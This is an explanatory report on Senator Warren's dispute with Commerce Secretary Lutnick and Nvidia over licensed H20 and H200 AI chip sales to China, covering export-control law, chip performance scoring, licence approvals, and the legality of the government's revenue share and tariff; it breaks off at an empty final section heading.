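# Senator Warren's dispute with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Nvidia over AI chip sales to China

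## The chips, the licences and the policy reversals

Since April 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has fought the Trump administration over the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China by Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips. The dispute concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fall below the American export limits of the time, and the H200, a much stronger chip of the same generation. The administration first restricted the H20, then agreed to license it for a share of the revenue, and in December 2025 announced a similar arrangement for the H200. Warren and other members of Congress dispute whether the sales are safe for the United States and whether the government may take the money. They also want Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to account for the decisions. Nvidia and the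 administration reply that licensed sales persuade foreign developers to use American technology. Huang testified before Warren's committee on 3 December 2026, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick has agreed to appear there on 17 December.

### Who decides on chip exports

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 lets the executive branch list sensitive goods and forbid their shipment abroad without an export licence. Under the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. Each licence covers a given item going to a given country or customer.

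The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications together with other departments, and much depends on the review policy it has set for the class of goods. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the product, the buyer and the safeguards without a fixed starting point. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved chips like the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

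ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for public comment. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. The government can therefore change its chip policy without a vote in Congress or a waiting period, which helps explain how it could reverse itself so often in so short a time. The same act bars licence fees and gives Congress certain rights to information, and both provisions are relevant to the dispute.

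### Warren, Lutnick and Huang

Warren is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which oversees export controls. She can question witnesses, invite some of her own and write to officials, but she cannot issue a subpoena alone. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, has also pressed Nvidia over smuggled chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren accuses Huang of raising his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and asks why the government let him.

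Lutnick heads the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Combs, in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*, describes him as the official who largely crafts export policy, but he does not do so alone. Trump announced the H200 decision himself, and when BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, made the official case for the H200 in a January 2026 BIS statement, saying that selling it "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*, from November 2026,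 Lutnick's critics ask whether his ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Huang contributed to a lack of oversight.

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993. He holds no public office, and his company is legally an applicant like any other. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he bases his view of chip sales on the principles that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He adds that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He had resigned as chief executive before the hearing, and Nvidia reinstated him in November 2026.

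Licensed sales to China have so far been a small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, they made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%, of its $115.8 billion revenue, while data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. The China figure reflects only what the US and Chinese governments allowed Nvidia to sell, so it is a poor guide to what an open Chinese market would be worth to the company.

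### Training, inference and the scoring of chips

AI developers use chips for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by adjusting billions of numerical weights to improve its output. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually spread over thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers.

The export rules score a chip mainly on arithmetic. The score, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it performs them on:

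TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Longer numbers are more precise and take more work to process. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at a certain speed can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so multiplying speed by bit length puts the two on the same scale. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's specifications put the H20 at about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 296 trillion and the score stays the same. That is about half the main export-control limit when Nvidia designed the chip, which was 4,800. A second test covers some lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of performance into each square millimetre. The H20 did not meet that test either, because it is a large chip with little arithmetic for its size. The H200 reaches about 989 trillion operations a second on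 16-bit numbers, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 | 4,800 |

In the versions made for large servers, the H100, Nvidia's main data centre chip before the H200, is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, but it has less memory and moves data in and out of it more slowly. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has better memory.

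Memory speed matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user (4,000 ÷ 70). The limit is about 48 for the H100 and 69 for the H200. Arithmetic speed is hardly a constraint, since each token needs roughly 140 billion operations and even the H20 could do enough of those for some 2,100 tokens a second.

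This advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip can use a single reading of the weights for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again as the group grows. The same is true when a chip takes in a long prompt, because it can process the tokens together. The H20 can therefore beat the H100 at some inference work, but it falls far behind in training. A score based on arithmetic reflects the H20's weakness in training but not its strength in inference. Warren's office stressed that strength in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), which described the H20 as a powerful inference chip, suited to running AI models on a large scale.

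### From April 2025 to December 2026

The Biden administration began the current controls in 2022, when it required licences to export certain advanced chips to China. It later restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that the H20 uses, but according to the same release it never finalised limits on the H20 itself. At the start of 2025, Nvidia could ship the chip to China freely.

In April 2025, news organisations reported that the Commerce Department had paused a plan to restrict the H20. In a letter her office released on 14 April, Warren urged Lutnick to go ahead with the plan. The administration imposed a licence requirement that month, and shipments stopped.

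In July 2025, the administration reversed course. After a trip to Beijing, Huang said the administration had given assurances that H20 sales could resume. He said deliveries would begin soon. Five Democratic senators asked Lutnick to reconsider. A Commerce spokesperson told Combs that the Biden administration had let the H20 flow freely into China, that the Trump administration was the first to require a licence for it, and that officials would consider each application carefully.

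Huang met Trump on 6 August 2025. The department started issuing H20 licences two days later, the Financial Times reported. On 10 August Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD would give the same share of revenue from its MI308 chip. At the end of the month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the 15% into force. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported.

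Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025 and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. On 8 December (the date given in a legal analysis on JD Supra), he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

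BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial for chips that were already on sale in the United States and had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, both named in the rule, fall under both limits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds.

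To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they leave the country, though it may test a sample from each batch. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the internet, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS can still refuse an applicant who meets every condition. The presumption of denial remains for chips shipped to China from a third country and for Chinese-owned companies that want the chips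 outside China.

**July to November 2026.** On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China had its own licensing system. In August the Chinese government approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). James put each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

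Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the third quarter followed, consisting of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Kress, then interim chief executive, gave analysts the figure on 17 November, and that Nvidia had again stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

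As of December 2026, the newest rule is one that took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with chips outside China. Until then, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without anyone needing a licence for the service. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s at 15,824 TPP each.

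BIS also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers there. It did so because of the risk of diversion, in which chips are moved after an apparently lawful sale to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the January policy among the provisions the new rule changes, so direct sales of the H200 to China still appear to qualify for case-by-case review. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

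## Whether the sales strengthen China

Warren made her case in three letters to Lutnick in 2025. The first, in April, was about the H20. She wrote again in July, with four other Democratic senators, after the administration agreed to license that chip, and in December about the H200, five days before Trump approved its sale. She argued that the chips would help China's AI companies and its military, and that American buyers were short of chips. Lutnick, Trump and Nvidia replied that China was getting an inferior product. They also said the United States was better off if Chinese developers relied on Nvidia than on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

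### The three letters

In the letter of 15 April, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren began with a change in how AI models improve. Developers had improved earlier models mostly by using more computing power to train them. Reasoning models, such as the R1 model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025, also improve when they use more computing power to answer, because they write out a long series of intermediate steps before they reply. The H20 is well suited to this work, which is called inference. Warren wrote that the H20 and similar chips would "powerfully shape the balance of military power in the Pacific."

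Warren cited industry reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. She put that at over a million chips, far more than China could make itself, and wrote that some of the buyers had well-documented ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company could not get enough advanced chips, and Nvidia had warned of a backlog for Blackwell chips until the end of 2025. Warren concluded that Nvidia appeared to be putting large Chinese companies ahead of American start-ups and small businesses.

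The July letter carried more political weight. Warren signed it with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and with Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the armed services, intelligence and defence spending panels. *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision to Resume AI Chip* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, quotes them as calling limits on leading-edge chips "the defining barrier" to China's catching up in AI. The senators acknowledged that the H20 and AMD's MI308 differed from the H100, but argued that both gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not, and cited China's eagerness to buy them as evidence. They also objected to using security controls as a concession in trade talks.

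Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, joined Warren for the letter of 3 December, also published on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025). They wrote that Chinese firms were building data centres in the hope of installing over 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the chip ban his biggest problem. They repeated the point about supply, adding universities and national laboratories to the American buyers who would lose out. They also cited new evidence from the administration's own Justice Department, which in November had charged several people with trying to smuggle chips of the same kind to China. The department warned that China wanted them for "military modernization efforts" and for work on weapons of mass destruction.

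Republicans had similar worries. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department on 18 July 2025 how it would keep H20s away from users linked to the Chinese military. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the H20 decision "not my favorite thing," according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*. In January 2026, Brian Mast of Florida, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later his committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, Roll Call (2026) reported.

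### The case for selling

Lutnick made the administration's argument most fully in a CNBC interview on 15 July 2025. "We don't sell them our best stuff," he said, describing the H20 as "the fourth one down." Quartz reported that he thought China "more than capable" of building its own chips. He argued that the United States should therefore stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack."

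The stack is the chips and the software that runs on them. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's software have to rework them to use another maker's chips, so the longer they use Nvidia's system, the harder it is to leave. Every sale to these developers is also one that Huawei does not make. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, stressed this second effect on the day of Lutnick's interview, telling CNBC that the H20 was a "deprecated chip" and that it was important to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

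A week later Lutnick said the government's early concerns about the H20 no longer applied, because the chip was now only Nvidia's fourth best and was comparable to Huawei's best. He also said the United States had offered to lift the restriction in exchange for easier access to Chinese rare earth magnets. On 11 August Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025).

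In response to the senators' July letter, an Nvidia representative told Combs that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities," that it helped America win over developers worldwide, and that the government had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction." In August the company compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where it said America had lost its lead.

Huang wanted to sell China more than a fourth-best chip. In December 2025 he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first," but also that Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can," The Next Web reported. His written testimony a year later was more guarded, and he did not repeat the call for competitive chips for China. He still said that the world should build on American technology and that America should come first, and he added a defence of open models,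 which he said help researchers examine and improve AI. He called the approach to China a matter of "earnest policy debates" and admitted that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently.

### Is the H20 obsolete?

Trump's description is fair for training, since the H20 is slow at arithmetic and Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell. But it is misleading for inference, because the H20's faster memory can let it serve a single user more quickly than the H100. If a reasoning model with 70 billion weights writes 10,000 tokens before giving its answer, the user waits at least 175 seconds with an H20 and 209 with an H100.

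More than 20 former national security officials and researchers, including Matt Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the same comparison in a July 2025 letter to the administration. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20*, they wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, although the United States bans sales of the H100 to China because of its capabilities. The H20 does so only for some inference work, but that is enough to refute the claim that the chip is useless. Inference has also become part of training, because developers improve reasoning models by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones.

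Lutnick's comparison with Huawei weakens his own argument. If the H20 only matched Huawei's best chip, it was not ahead of what China could build, and Chinese developers had little technical reason to stay with it. It was also not obsolete by Chinese standards. The senators held that the H20 could do things Chinese chips could not, but their evidence was mainly that China wanted it. A buyer may want a foreign chip because it is better, because its software is familiar, or because domestic factories cannot make enough. Warren's April point about volume is therefore safer, since a million extra chips would add a great deal of computing power even if each were no better than Huawei's.

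The debate over obsolescence matters less for the H200. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, a group of House members cited projections that China would be unable to make a chip with the same processing power until 2028 (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They wrote that the H200 had six times the processing power of the chips then allowed. If the projections are right, the United States had gone from selling China a chip that Lutnick considered equal to Huawei's to selling one about two years ahead of Chinese production. Lutnick's principle of staying one step ahead permits this because it sets no fixed limit on chip power and calls for selling stronger chips whenever Huawei improves.

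### American buyers and the shortage

Warren's evidence from early 2025 shows that advanced chips were scarce in the United States, but not that H20 sales made them scarcer. American companies were waiting mainly for Blackwell chips, and cancelling the sale of an H20 already in a warehouse would not have shortened their wait. Making new H20s could have lengthened it, because the two lines compete for advanced manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory. The former officials were referring to this competition when they wrote that every H20 for China "requires scarce resources" that could go to chips for American developers. Neither they nor Warren gave a figure for delayed American orders.

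The administration took the risk seriously enough to write supply conditions into the H200 rule, and actual sales have stayed far below the rule's cap of half the American volume. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter reported in August, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In the next quarter, all licensed sales to China came to about 2%. Even if those sales had displaced sales to Americans dollar for dollar, which is unlikely, the loss would have been small.

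Larger sales could have had a larger effect. Exporters applied to send China 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Nvidia sought 445,000 H200s for Tencent in a single application. Warren's warning about supply fits the volume exporters requested much better than the volume Nvidia later shipped.

### Military use and the Justice Department

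On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling chips there. A Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. In the department's announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for southern Texas, called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications." Trump wrote on social media that he would allow sales to "approved customers" under conditions that protected national security, according to The Washington Times (2025).

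The House members who wrote to Lutnick in January pointed out that the two announcements were hours apart. They asked whether he agreed with the Justice Department's description and, if he did, how he could justify the sales. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

One possible answer is that a licence, unlike smuggling, lets the government choose the customers, set conditions and refuse anyone it distrusts. A chip can be dangerous in the wrong hands and acceptable in a civilian data centre, and the same Justice Department release described the H100 and H200 as having both civilian and military uses. But Ganjei said that the country that controls these chips "will control AI technology," which is an argument against letting China have them at all. The licensing defence also depends on the government being able to tell civilian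 customers from military ones and to know what happens to the chips after delivery.

The evidence of military use is indirect. In their December letter, Warren and Kim relied on the Justice Department's warning about what China wanted and on a Reuters report in which an American official said DeepSeek was aiding China's military. The former officials wrote that they expected the military to use H20s, although the largest buyers were nominally civilian companies. None of this shows that a licensed H20 or H200 was used in a Chinese weapons programme. Nvidia's flat denial is no better supported, because the government's view of a sale does not cover every program the customer later runs on the chip.

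In November 2026 Mast's committee released licence records showing that Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review," according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Some of the approved buyers joined the list only after Commerce had cleared their licences, and the list reflects the Pentagon's judgement of a company's ties, not of how it uses its chips. Still, the listings undercut the idea that the licences went only to buyers the American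 government considered free of military links.

### "Nearly a million" chips

At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren accused Huang of dismissing worries about the Chinese military while Nvidia "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China," some of them to Chinese military companies. YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) gives no source or period for the number. The closest public figure is the total in the House records, 879,868, which counts approvals for both Nvidia and AMD chips. That total comes from the BIS summary of 11 May 2026, which marks the licences "Approved, not shipped."

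| What the figure counts | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips in licence applications | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD | 272,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s reportedly delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | about 20,000 | Summer 2026 |

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on how many chips it delivered. If it had shipped all 879,868 approved chips for the $2.4 billion it reported in November, each would have sold for about $2,700. The orders in Warren's April 2025 letter imply a price of up to $16,000 for the much weaker H20. At $16,000 a chip, which is probably too low for an H200, $2.4 billion would buy 150,000 chips. The previous quarter's sales, at less than 1% of $89 billion, would add fewer than 56,000. Nvidia therefore probably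 delivered at most around 200,000 licensed chips in those two quarters, less than a quarter of the number approved.

Warren's "nearly a million" is far too high as a count of H200s sold under Trump's policy, though it could be closer to the truth on a broader count. The House records end in May, and Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had since received approval. Nvidia also sold H20s to China without a licence before April 2025. If Warren included those, she was counting a trade that began under the Biden administration.

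Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein told CNBC the approvals were "not that many," since the government had approved about one chip in four. That rate does not show whether the approvals were excessive, because exporters can ask for far more chips than they expect to get. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny." Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions.

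### Dependence and Beijing's response

The dependence argument holds only if Chinese companies buy American chips in quantity and China therefore puts less effort into making its own. Pottinger called the claim that sales would discourage Huawei a "fantasy," according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. There is also evidence against withholding chips. In July 2025 the investment bank Jefferies reported that strict American controls had led China to build up its own chipmaking, with Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC making progress. China has good reason to want its own industry under either policy, since it would need substitutes at once if America withheld chips and could face another reversal like the one in April 2025 if America sold them.

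The second reason became clear with Lutnick's interview, which showed Beijing that dependence was the purpose of the sales. Senior Chinese leaders found the word "addicted" insulting, and the authorities told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to OODA Loop, which cited the Financial Times. China had already been moving away from foreign chips for several years, so the remark at most sped up that effort.

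China treated the H200 similarly. Its government let in only small batches, and as of August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what their American licences reportedly allowed. This complicates the senators' argument, which relies on China being eager for the chips. Chinese companies wanted them, but their government restricted imports, presumably to protect demand for domestic chips.

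The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, argued in July that limited imports suit Beijing because they relieve China's shortage of computing power and buy time for "a fuller transition" to domestic chips. If that is right, Lutnick's policy has the opposite of its intended effect. American chips keep Chinese AI companies going while Huawei catches up, and Beijing can cut the imports once it no longer needs them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on an interpretation of China's intentions. Showing whether H200 sales slowed or helped Huawei would require figures on its orders and investment with and without American competition.

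Sales have been too small to test either side's prediction. A few months of restricted deliveries could hardly have made China's developers dependent on Nvidia, and they gave Chinese companies much less computing power than Warren feared when she wrote of a million chips. Nvidia halted those deliveries in November 2026 and left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

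## The government's share of the revenue and the charge of bought access

The Trump administration set the government's share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue at 15% for the H20 chip and 25% for the H200. Critics in Congress say these charges are unlawful, regardless of how the sales affect China. Warren also suggests that Huang and Nvidia won approval for the sales with gifts to the president's causes.

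How the law treats a payment to the government depends on what triggers it. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids agencies from charging a licence fee for handling an export licence application. The Constitution forbids export taxes, which are charged on goods because they leave the country, but Congress has given the president several ways to impose tariffs on imports. A political donation goes to a committee or project that a politician favours, not to the Treasury, and it becomes a bribe if the donor gives it in exchange for an official act.

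### The 15% deal

By Trump's account, he asked in August 2025 for 20% of H20 sales and Huang talked him down to 15%, Fortune reported. AMD accepted the same rate for its MI308. Oelofse (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*, put the two companies' projected sales in China at more than $25 billion, which would give the government more than $3.75 billion.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called it "a creative idea and solution." The Commerce Department had already begun to issue the licences, but The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal* reported that Leavitt said the department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics.

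### The objections of August and September 2025

In a letter to Trump on 15 August, Warren and five other Senate Democrats said the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws" and called the payment, in effect, a commission on a sale to America's main rival. They asked who had negotiated it, what legal standards the administration had applied, how it would calculate and collect the money, and how it would spend it. Nvidia repeated that the H20 posed no military danger and added that banning it had "cost American taxpayers billions of dollars, without any benefit," according to The Hill, but neither point answers the legal objection.

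Fifteen House Democrats set out the legal case more fully on 11 September, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025). They quoted the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." They also cited *United States v. IBM*, a 1996 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods even though the tax did not single out exports.

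Calling the payment a fee would not necessarily make it lawful. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo was a tax, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. A percentage of chip revenue is just as poor a measure of the cost of reviewing a licence. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute also considered the 15% a standard tax under another name and predicted that the deal would not last.

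The letter does not address a weakness in the constitutional argument. Nvidia's chips are made mainly in Taiwan, and an H20 shipped directly from there to China is never exported from an American state. A court could find that the clause does not protect it, even though American law requires a licence for the shipment.

The representatives' second argument avoids this problem because ECRA bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, wherever the chips are. The government could reply that it charges nothing for the application and only takes a share of later sales. Trump made that defence harder when he said, as quoted in the letter, that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release."

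The administration could also argue that the payment was voluntary, since a company may agree to give the government money and a gift is neither a tax nor a fee. Nvidia's August 2025 filing offers some support for this, because it described the 15% as an "expectation" of government officials and not as a legal duty. But Nvidia also warned in that filing that a request for the money could "subject us to litigation, increase our costs, and harm our competitive position" (quoted in Capital Brief, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with calling the payment a gift. Nvidia could not ship the H20 without a licence, and Trump said the payment was his condition for granting one. Nvidia's consent shows that the deal was worth more to it than no sales at all, but the same is true of most businesses that pay a tax to stay open.

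Representative Moolenaar, a Republican, said there were "questions about the legal basis" for the revenue share and warned against giving the government a reason to grant licences, according to Newsday (2025). Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said the government should not allow the H20's sale if the chip was a security risk, and had no reason to impose the extra charge if it was not. A defender could answer that a small risk may be worth taking for a large enough benefit. The administration did not publish an estimate of the risk to compare with its 15% share.

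### The 25% tariff on the H200

Trump called the 25% charge on the H200 a tariff when he announced it in December 2025. At first it was unclear how it could be one, since tariffs apply to imports and these chips were going to China. In a letter to Lutnick on 12 January 2026, published by the Office of Rep. Amo, House members called the charge "likely illegal" under ECRA and asked how the administration planned to collect it.

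Trump answered two days later in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026). It imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. A White House fact sheet listed the H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered, according to Supply Chain Dive. The duty took effect on 15 January, the same day as the new licensing rule.

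An H200 made in Taiwan could go straight to China, but the licence requires an inspection in the United States first. Customs officials charge the 25% duty when the chip enters the country, and it leaves again after the inspection. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out.

If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s and declares the same value at the border, it owes a 25% duty of $250 million, which is $100 million more than under the 15% deal. But the duty is based on the value the importer declares, while the 15% was a share of revenue. If the declared value of the same chips were $800 million, the duty would be $200 million.

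The tariff is easier to reconcile with the ban on licence fees than with the ban on export taxes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not collect it, a different statute authorises it, and importers owe it whether or not they have applied for an export licence. Opponents can still argue that the government is charging for the licence indirectly, because a company cannot use the licence without importing the chips and paying the tariff.

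The administration can argue that the duty is not an export tax, because it falls on entry and the proclamation mentions neither China nor export licences. But in practice the duty falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country, because the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The H200 is also now routed through the United States and so exported from an American state, which removes the weak point in the constitutional argument against the 15% deal.

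The tariff's stated purpose also fits these chips poorly. Section 232 is meant to deal with harmful imports, and the proclamation's stated aims include reducing reliance on foreign chips and encouraging American manufacturing. An H200 bound for China stops in the United States only because the government requires it to be tested there, and the stop neither harms nor helps American manufacturing. On 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% charge, Lutnick sent him the finding that chip imports threatened national security. Lutnick's department had started that investigation in April, so it did not begin as a way to justify the charge. Courts have often given presidents wide latitude under Section 232, and no court appears to have ruled on this use of it.

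Nvidia would be an obvious company to bring a case, because it said in its August quarterly report that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers (Nvidia, 2026). But it would be suing the government that decides on its licences. The objection about incentives also still applies to the tariff, because the Treasury earns more when BIS approves more chips.

### What the government has collected

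There is no sign that the administration ever wrote the 15% into a rule or collected it. Nvidia reported in August 2025 that no such regulation existed. In its November filing, it reported about $50 million in H20 revenue under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The government's full share of that would have been $7.5 million, compared with the $3.75 billion implied by projected sales.

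The 25% duty has a firmer legal basis and has probably raised more. Nvidia (2026) told investors in May that it had received H200 licences since February but had not yet earned any revenue under them. In the three months to 26 July, its shipments came to less than 1% of $89.0 billion in data centre revenue, so the duty on them would be at most about $220 million. If all of the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported in November came from H200s, the duty would be about $600 million.

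That makes roughly $820 million, an estimate based on sales rather than recorded receipts. The true figure could be lower if Nvidia declared less than the sale price or if some of the chips were H20s, and higher if Nvidia imported chips for inspection but did not sell them. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, so the duty will bring in little more unless they resume.

### The dinner and the donations

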